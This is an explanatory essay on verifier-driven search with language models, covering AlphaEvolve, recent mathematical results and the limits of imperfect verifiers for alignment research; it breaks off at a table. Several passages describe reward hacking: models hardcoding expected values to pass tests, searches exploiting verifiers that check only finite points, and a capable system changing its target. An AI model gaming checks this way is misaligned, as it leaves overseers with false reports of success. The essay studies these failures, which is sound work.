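# Can verifier-driven search do alignment research when few answers can be checked?

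## What is verifier-driven search, and what does alignment research need to find out?

In verifier-driven search, a computer produces many candidate answers to a problem, a verifier checks each one, and the search keeps those with the best scores. A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a benchmark or a judge. The method is old, but it has become much more productive since developers began using large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to propose candidates. It works best in mathematics and programming, where a machine can often check an answer in seconds.

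AI alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and on finding out whether they do. Capability researchers work on making AI systems more capable. AI companies now use AI agents for both kinds of research. These agents are models that run code and act on the results without a person directing each step. An agent searching for a faster algorithm can measure its success directly, but many alignment questions have no such measure, so it is not obvious what a search should aim for.

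### The search loop

AlphaEvolve, a system built by Google DeepMind, is a well-documented example. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain it with a puzzle: connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without ever forming a triangle or a loop of four lines. A traditional program starts from a random drawing, adds or removes a line, keeps the change if the score improves, and carries on until no change helps. AlphaEvolve instead searches among computer programs that produce such drawings:

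1. A generator, in this case an LLM, receives some of the better programs found so far and writes altered versions of them.
2. A verifier runs each new program and gives the result a number, such as the count of lines minus a penalty for any forbidden shape.
3. Selection keeps the programs with the higher scores.
4. Those programs go back to the generator as material for the next round.

An LLM call takes vastly more time and compute than redrawing one line, so AlphaEvolve can try far fewer candidates than the traditional program. But many elegant mathematical objects can be described in short code, and a search among programs tends to reach them before the many more untidy near-misses. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues mostly used, each program is a search procedure that has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one slow LLM proposal can lead to millions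 of quick checks.

### Which kinds of search are brute force?

People often call all of this "brute force". The term fits when success depends mostly on the number of tries, which is truer of some methods than others.

The simplest form of search is blind enumeration, in which a program goes through the possibilities in order or at random and ignores both what anyone knows about the problem and how earlier attempts turned out. Trying every combination on a lock is an example.

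In repeated sampling, a model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in each answer, and a verifier picks the best one. No attempt builds on another, so the budget goes entirely toward making more of them. The title of *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) alludes to monkeys at typewriters, which would almost never write a program that ran. A model's attempts are educated guesses by comparison, because it has learned from a great deal of human code and writes mostly sensible programs.

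Evolutionary search, which includes AlphaEvolve, adds feedback by using good candidates to shape later ones. How much this feedback helps is an open question. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method per problem. Plain repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four of the nine. A slightly richer method, which shows the model a random handful of earlier programs that ran, matched or beat it on six. However, in the developers' own tests, reported in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), choosing parent programs by score clearly beat random search at packing circles into a square. The two findings do not conflict much, because Gideoni and colleagues also found the evolutionary system narrowly ahead on circle packing.

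Their more interesting result is that, on one problem, a human decision about where to search helped more than any of the search algorithms. The problem was an inequality where a lower number is better, and every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 and stopped there. When the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

The newest kind of search uses agents that read the logs of their earlier experiments, which blind enumeration ignores. A widely copied example is autoresearch, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reproduces instructions for an agent of this type: think of a change, edit the training code, run the experiment, read and record the result, keep the change if the score improved and undo it if not, then repeat. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter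 tuning* (2026) formally describes such an agent as a policy π(cₜ | Hₜ₋₁), a rule for choosing experiment cₜ based on the history Hₜ₋₁ of all earlier experiments.

An agent can have a full log of its past failures and still not learn from them. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine methods 24 hours each to improve the training of a small language model. Some settings make the computer run out of memory, which wastes the trial. Random search wasted 56% of its trials this way. Two LLM-based methods that used a mid-sized open model were shown every past failure but still wasted 48% and 61%, while a conventional optimiser with no knowledge of language models wasted 11%. When the researchers let Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, rewrite the training code freely, it wasted only 5% and finished practically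 level with the best conventional optimiser. "Brute force" is therefore a poor description of search by an agent that can use its history, although an agent that can't is effectively doing random search that uses more compute.

### The arithmetic of many tries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the verifier never makes a mistake. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

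P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a generator is right on average once in a thousand tries (p = 0.001), a thousand tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one right answer, and five thousand have a 99.3% chance. For small p, it takes about 1/p tries to reach the 63% chance, so a generator that is ten times more likely to be right needs only a tenth as many tries. Evolutionary systems and log-reading agents are designed to raise p as they run, so the formula describes them only roughly.

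Brown and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts at fixing real software faults. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model from 2024, fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each. With 250 attempts at each fault, at least one attempt passed the tests in 56% of cases. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%.

Verifier-driven search can work only if p is above zero. In the same study, the Pythia models, which were trained on comparatively little code, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 tries at each. In principle, a model that gives every possible text some tiny probability will eventually reach the answer, but if p is one in a trillion, the search would take too many tries to be practical.

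A model's average success rate can also be much higher than its chance of solving most problems. Gemma-2B, another small model, solved 0.02% of the same programming problems with one try. If every problem had that same chance, the formula predicts that 10,000 tries would have solved about 86% of them, but the actual figure was 7.1%. Gemma's successes were concentrated on a few problems, and its chance on most of the others was far below the average. This matters for research because the questions people most want to settle are likely to be the ones with the smallest p.

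The verifier also has to be accurate. The formula gives the chance that at least one try is correct, but the verifier still has to identify which one. Five thousand tries at p = 0.001 yield about five correct answers and 4,995 wrong ones. A verifier that passes one wrong answer in a hundred would return about fifty wrong answers along with the five correct ones.

### What makes a verifier good

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Checking can also be the harder part. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but it would take years to learn whether it does any good. Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task depends on how verifiable the task is, and lists five things that help: agreement on what a good answer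 is, fast checking, the ability to check many answers at once, low noise, and a graded score. Karpathy, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), asks for an environment that can be reset, allows many attempts, and rewards success.

The verifier must first be fast and use little compute, because the search runs it on every candidate. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of LLM samples and needed a check that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so each check can run for hours.

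A verifier is accurate if its verdicts match the ground truth, meaning the correct answer to the question asked. When researchers can't measure a property directly, they measure a proxy that they hope correlates with it. For example, an exam grade is a proxy for understanding. A verifier can measure the proxy perfectly and still be a poor guide to the property itself.

A verifier that is accurate on ordinary candidates can still fail in a search, because the search favours whatever scores well, including candidates that exploit mistakes in the scoring. In some of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, a condition had to hold everywhere, but the verifier tested it only at a finite set of points, and AlphaEvolve found false solutions that passed at those points and failed elsewhere. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that models sometimes pass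 software tests by writing the expected values directly into the code. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the task's designers did not intend. One partial defence is to prevent the agent from controlling the scoring, and *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) includes an "evaluator-owned outcome" in its definition of a research trial.

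It also helps if the score shows partial progress. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wanted to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting the touching pairs, because it rewarded near misses. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar point about AI research in his episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. A team that wants to train a model twice as fast can see when it is halfway there, while a mathematician often cannot tell how close a proof is. A graded score replaces a single step that has a tiny p in the formula with a series of steps that each have a larger p.

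Finally, the check must be safe to run. Neither Wei nor Karpathy lists this requirement, which is understandable because a wrong answer to a sudoku does no harm. Karpathy's requirement that a reset be possible comes closest, because some tests leave no chance of another attempt if the candidate fails.

### Three questions

Capability and alignment researchers use many of the same methods but differ in what they can check, which is easiest to see in specific questions.

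A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on an AI chip. To check a new one, an engineer confirms that its output is still correct and times it. The timing directly measures what the engineer wants to improve, and testing a slow candidate takes only a few seconds. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announcement reports that the system made an important kernel in the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Not all capability research is this easy to check. In the Greenblatt interview, Dwarkesh Patel objects that an idea such as scaling laws, the regular relation between a model's size, its data and its performance, takes much longer to validate than a tweak to a small training run. Still, a better model does eventually get a better score.

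*Does this training method reduce sycophancy on a benchmark?* Sycophancy, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, define it, is caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. In their set-up an AI agent devises a training method, applies it to a small model for about half an hour, and receives a score from a separate evaluator. The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

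(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

A model that started at 0.6 and rose to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, would get 0.5. The evaluator also includes one benchmark that the agent never sees. This is alignment research with a quick, cheap and safe verifier. But the benchmark is still a proxy. It shows whether the model gives in less often on the test questions, and some doubt remains about how the model will behave with real users over long conversations.

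Alignment research needs to find out whether a model will behave well when it is far more capable than its overseers. The ground truth is what the model would do once people relied on it and it had real opportunities to cause harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that nobody can safely put a powerful AI in that position to see what it does. Researchers have to work from proxies, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal workings and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. That judgement has no clear criteria for success. Researchers also can't count on later experiments to expose earlier mistakes, as scientists usually do, because a mistake may be exposed by the very disaster the research was meant to prevent.

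Researchers can imitate the problem on a small scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a stronger model using only a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The results are scored from 0, no better than the weak teacher, to 1, as good as training on the correct labels. Wen and colleagues can compute this score because they have the correct labels and hide them from the agents. For a model more capable than every human judge, there may be no correct labels to score against.

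Search can clearly improve a score on a sycophancy benchmark or a weak-to-strong test. The dispute is over how much such scores can show about a model whose work its overseers can no longer check, and whether anyone can build verifiers that address that question more directly.

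## What has search achieved where answers are cheap to check?

Verifier-driven search has had its best results in algorithm design and mathematics. In 2023 it improved a record in a puzzle little known outside mathematics. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The verifiers behind these results range from a stopwatch to a panel of experts, and some support much stronger conclusions than others.

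### Algorithms and kernels

In 2023, FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, was applied to the cap set problem. The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, so that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) reported that FunSearch had written a short program that builds a set of 512. The verifier was simple code that counted the points and looked for lines, so people could accept the new set without trusting the LLM or understanding its program. However, a search like this can only raise the record, and finding a set of 512 doesn't settle whether a set of 513 exists.

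AlphaEvolve runs the same kind of loop on longer programs, some of which Google now uses. One is a rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Its verifier was a simulator that replayed past workloads, and Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the rule recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. For kernels, the verifier was a correctness test and a timer. Besides the 23% gain on a Gemini kernel, AlphaEvolve made part of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for language models, up to 32.5% faster. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer on about three quarters and beat it on about a fifth.

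Kernels are still among the easiest targets for a search, although some kernel searches have produced code that passed their tests when it shouldn't have. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt predicted that AI systems doing research would be "incredibly superhuman" at kernels and other work with very short feedback loops, and merely good at the rest.

### Two false conjectures

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the disproof as the first time an LLM had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

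A program that counts distances in a drawing could not have verified the result, because the conjecture is about what happens as the number of points grows without limit. The disproof needed ever larger sets of points and an argument that the number of unit distances in them grows fast enough. Nine outside mathematicians checked that argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Such a panel can judge a finished proof but is far too slow to score thousands of drafts during a search.

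The Jacobian conjecture fell in July, and in this case almost anyone can do the checking. The conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers to several others using only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or squashes space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible in the neighbourhood of every point, and the conjecture held that it must then be reversible as a whole. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, sets out the counterexample on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With inputs x, y and z, the three outputs are:

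- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation gives a determinant of −2 everywhere. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map is not reversible. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result by computer on the day of the announcement, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the mathematician Akhil Mathew prompted the question and that Anthropic's Claude Fable did work leading to the map.

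### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so a program can apply his method repeatedly, which reduces the total to about n^2.81 (log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81). The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach.

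AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Applied recursively, it multiplies n-by-n matrices in roughly n^2.79 operations. Theorists had already lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by more abstract routes, and many of them expected the true value to be 2.

On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. It established that fast enough algorithms exist without constructing one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied an explicit algorithm four weeks later. Pass's central device obtains c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, at the price of slightly longer inputs. Repeating it in the right way gives any exponent above

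(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, just under the old record. For c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. The algorithm's fixed overheads are far too large for practical use, so a kernel engineer would gain more from AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup.

On 24 November OpenAI released the other half, a proof that no algorithm can beat 9/4. Testing algorithms could not have established this, because the claim covers every possible algorithm. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than the minimum size that a separate theorem sets for such networks, so the algorithm cannot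 exist.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had expected that proving ω is above 2 would be almost as hard as settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he writes that a proof that P and NP differ now seems "not far" off.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function equals zero at certain inputs, and their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than as a conventional paper.

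Lean is a programming language for mathematics introduced in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A mathematician or an AI writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code. A comparatively small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The kernel rejects a proof with any step missing, even a step whose absence a person skimming the proof might overlook.

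One day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. Checking by human readers can take much longer. Alessandro Maria Masullo's separate attempt on the same problem, written without AI, is more than 900 pages long. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it when Williams wrote on 24 November.

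### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker certifies that a formal statement follows from a known set of axioms, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. A mathematician's post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example. Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Someone who types this into Lean in the obvious way gets a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, although no proof of it will pass.

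The opposite mistake, a formal statement that is easier to prove than the real theorem, is more worrying in a search, because a system could prove the easier version and appear to have settled a famous question. Such mistakes can be hard to spot in long statements. The AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the trickiest ones.

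A formal proof sometimes covers less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena puts the number of formalised theorems at 290, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never presented the code as complete. It has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof.

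The gap between the formal version of the 9/4 theorem and the paper's version is less serious. According to Maier, the formal version covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper's main theorem also allows division. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not help over infinite number systems. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) records that two different checkers accepted a separate rebuild of the code for the network bound.

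The Riemann proof is in a stronger position because other people had already written the statement it had to prove. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined it. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

The checker might also be faulty. Lean's developers had disclosed a kernel bug only months earlier, and an AI that searches hard for an accepted proof might find a bug that lets an invalid proof through before it finds a valid one. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with mathematical proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code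 in the original files could not interfere with them. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A check that counts as easy can still take a lot of computing power. Anthropic formalised a known proof of Fermat's last theorem in 13 million lines. The Xena blogger's computer ran out of memory on the check, which had to be run on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. That is still very little effort compared with the months that experts can spend checking a long manuscript.

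A checked proof may also leave mathematicians with little idea why the theorem is true. Rubinstein has been drafting a readable guide to the Riemann proof with help from three AI systems. Its second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove, so readers have to go back to the Lean code for those. A version of the proof only 76,000 lines long appeared three days later, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. Even so, Aaronson thinks it may take years to understand the new results.

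### How much of this was brute force?

Some AI mathematics has been brute force. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* episode, Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, describes one AI system as a brute-force solver. In 2024 it could solve geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students, in as little as nineteen seconds. AI had much more trouble with the contest's combinatorics problems, which are more like puzzles.

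By contrast, Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the Jacobian counterexample. He counts the conditions it has to meet. The map consists of three polynomials in three variables, with degrees up to seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree as high as 18. Every coefficient of that determinant except the constant term must be zero, which gives about 1,300 equations. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the map has at most 360 to adjust. With so many more equations than adjustable coefficients, one would expect no solution at all.

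The count rules out blind search among general polynomials. It is less decisive against a search limited to the right kind of polynomial, because the counterexample has a good deal of hidden structure. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. If the cubic changes slightly, its factors also move only slightly, and it stays clear which one is which. The multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires. The construction must then be cut down to three dimensions in a way that leaves an ordinary three-dimensional space. One type of cut achieves this, and Tao has no fully satisfying explanation of why.

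Mathematicians worked out this account after they had the formula. It shows that an insight was available, without showing whether Claude Fable used it.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude worked on the proof. They had been working on a simplified "toy" problem, where two quite different ideas combined well. Alpöge then steered the work toward a setting in the real problem that resembled the toy one. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He singles out one step, in which the proof adapts an older argument that uses multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart among whole numbers, so Claude proposed imitating it with a long chain of transformations, whose length grows with the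 size of the primes under study.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have managed it alone. The first claim fits Alpöge's own account, but the second is a guess, because nobody has reported giving Claude the same problem without Alpöge. Marcus's argument resembles the finding by Gideoni and colleagues that a human decision about where to search mattered more than the choice of search algorithm. Alpöge seems to have made such a decision, and Claude did most of the remaining work.

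In both cases, the models had raised p, the chance in the earlier formula that a single try succeeds, to a level where a feasible number of tries was enough. For the monkeys at typewriters, p is far too low for that. We could better estimate how many tries the models took from a count of the failed approaches than from any description of the one that worked.

### Solving problems and inventing concepts

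All four mathematical results answer questions people had already asked. Sanderson repeats a saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones come up with conjectures, and the greatest come up with definitions. He doubts that anyone could build a benchmark for coming up with conjectures or definitions. A company can announce that its model disproved a famous conjecture, but an announcement that the model had thought of a really good one would be much less convincing.

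Sanderson's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that it may take a hundred years to verify that a concept was worth having, and Sanderson supports this with the history of group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. By the sixteenth century mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree, and they wanted one for the fifth. In the eighteenth century Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the problem had to do with symmetry, specifically what happens to an expression when its variables trade places, but he solved nothing with this idea. About fifty years later Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists. Évariste Galois took the idea of symmetry much further, but his papers were incomplete and hard to follow, and the French academy rejected them. Mathematicians agreed on the value of what he had started only after many more people had worked on it.

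A verifier that checked only for a proof about fifth-degree equations would have given Abel full marks and Lagrange none. It would also have scored Galois's approach no higher than Abel's, although Galois's led to a new field with uses in physics and cryptography.

Patel raised a similar objection in his conversation with Greenblatt, saying that AI had found specific, checkable results but nothing on the level of group theory. Greenblatt replied that such achievements lie on a continuum, and that AI systems already produce what he calls "baby's first new theory", such as an interesting construction or a slightly different way of thinking about a problem. Founding group theory was among the greatest achievements in mathematics, so the lack of a comparable AI result shows only that AI has not reached that level yet.

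The matrix multiplication work gives Greenblatt some support. Pass started from a single lemma in OpenAI's proof, which obtained three products with the work usually needed for one, and generalised it into a framework that other researchers can use. The AI's proof evidently contained a reusable idea, but a person recognised it, separated it from the rest and named it. Sanderson's own example is also less clear-cut than it was. Before the Riemann proof, he thought that a solution might come from a connection between known fields, which would suit an AI trained on all of them, or might require a new theory. Alpöge's description sounds more like the first. Williams considers the proof too long and too rough for anyone to know yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

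Patel and Greenblatt are partly talking about different things. Greenblatt's continuum describes what AI systems can do, and it may well be right. Patel's hundred years refers to how long it takes to find out whether a new concept was any good. Even if a model became steadily better at inventing concepts, a search would still have no quick score for picking the best ones.

### When the verifier is a laboratory

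In protein design, the check is sound but slow. A designer proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into a shape that binds to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in a disease. A laboratory then has to make the protein and measure the binding. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported laboratory evidence of binding across five targets for proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

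A search for proofs can succeed with a success rate far below 11%, but in a laboratory that rate can determine whether a search is practical. If every design had an independent 11% chance of binding, twenty designs would give a 90% chance of at least one that binds. If the chance were one in a thousand, a laboratory would need about 2,300 designs to reach the same 90%. When each check takes days of laboratory work, most of the improvement has to come from better proposals. The specialised models helped by filtering out poor candidates before anyone had to make them.

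Binding is also only a proxy for what a drug developer wants. A protein can bind its target and still be toxic, break down in the body or have no effect on the disease.

### Conditions for success

In each of these cases, people decided what would count as success before the search began. Loeffler and Stoll wrote their formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis with no stake in Alpöge's proof, and the speed of a kernel meant the same thing before AlphaEvolve as it does now. Setting the target in advance matters more as the search becomes stronger, because a capable system that can influence the target can succeed more easily by changing it than by solving the problem.

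The check could also show whether an answer was correct even if nobody understood it, though understanding would be valuable for its own sake. The set of 512 points is valid however FunSearch came up with it, and the Riemann proof is correct even though hardly anyone can explain it yet.

Failures also did no harm beyond wasting some computing time on a false proof or a slow kernel, or some laboratory work on a protein that did not bind. Except in the protein tests, the verifiers also measured almost exactly what people wanted to know.

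## What does more search do when the check is imperfect?

Lean's kernel almost never accepts a wrong proof, but most verifiers make mistakes. Software tests miss bugs, benchmarks have a limited number of questions, and models trained to imitate human judgement sometimes give the worse of two answers a higher score. With verifiers like these, a longer search can return a wrong answer that passed the check, pick a candidate that scored well by luck, or optimize a proxy so far that results on the real goal get worse.

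### Wrong answers that pass

As before, let p be the chance that a single candidate is correct. Let t be the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. In a large batch, a fraction p·t of the candidates are correct and pass, while a fraction (1 − p)·f are wrong and pass. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

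Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer (t = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). On a problem where the generator is right 1% of the time, 17% of accepted answers are right. On a harder problem where it is right 0.01% of the time, only 0.2% are. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the generator produces far more wrong answers for each right one on the harder problem. For 90% of accepted answers to be right, f would have to be about 1 in 900 on the easier problem and 1 in 90,000 on the harder one.

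Further sampling doesn't improve these percentages, because the number of tries does not appear in the formula. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what happens when a system draws N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Its chance of submitting a correct answer is

p·t / s × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = p·t + (1 − p)·f

Here s is the chance that a candidate passes. With p at 1%, the system's chance of submitting a correct answer reaches 15% after 38 tries and never gets above 17%. After 500 tries it has almost certainly generated a correct answer, but it still submits a wrong one five times out of six.

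Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed this ceiling in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write short programs, used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier, and treated a much more thorough set of tests as the ground truth. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the thorough ones than those from stronger models. Even with unlimited tries, many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model of the time.

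Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many tries are worthwhile if a wrong program does damage. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. Models solve the easy tasks in their first few tries, so the answers that pass later come mostly from hard tasks, where p is low and an accepted answer is less likely to be correct. The study covered only programming, with tests written by people.

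Iyengar's follow-up uses published data from 26 models. On one of the same benchmarks, the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, even though the ones it writes are more plausible. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, the formula gives 97% of GPT-4o's passing programs as correct and 88% of Vicuna's. Still, a verifier tested on one generator's mistakes may pass a much larger share of a better generator's mistakes.

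### Lucky candidates

A verifier can also be right on average but noisy. Suppose a team tests 150 equally good training methods, and each measured score is the true quality plus a random error that follows a bell curve. The team keeps the method with the highest score. On average, that score is about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

On a benchmark of 400 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The winner of the 150 would therefore appear to be about 6.5 points better than the rest, even though it is no better. A researcher who had tried only one method and seen such a gain would reasonably conclude that it worked. The exaggeration keeps growing as the search gets larger, but slowly, from 1.5 standard errors for ten candidates to 3.2 for a thousand.

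Usually some candidates really are better than others. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a winner's lead is real when quality and error both follow bell curves:

expected true lead = measured lead × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, half of the lead is real. If the error variance is four times as large, only a fifth is real. Running each test four times would raise that fifth to a half, but would use four times the compute.

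Under these assumptions, a higher measured score always means a higher expected true score, so the search still tends to find better candidates. The only error is in the estimate of how much better they are.

### Pushing a proxy too far

Harder selection sometimes makes the result worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation with reward models, which are trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one a person would prefer.

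Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model play the part of the human. Its scores counted as the ground truth, or "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used these as proxies. In the experiments closest to repeated sampling, a language model wrote n answers to a prompt and the proxy picked its favourite. As n rose, the proxy's score kept going up, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The gold score followed the law

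true score = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

The logarithm is natural. The quantity d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would ordinarily write. The constant α reflects how quickly selection helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy breaks down. Both depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, values assumed for illustration, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples.

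| Samples (n) | Distance (d) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
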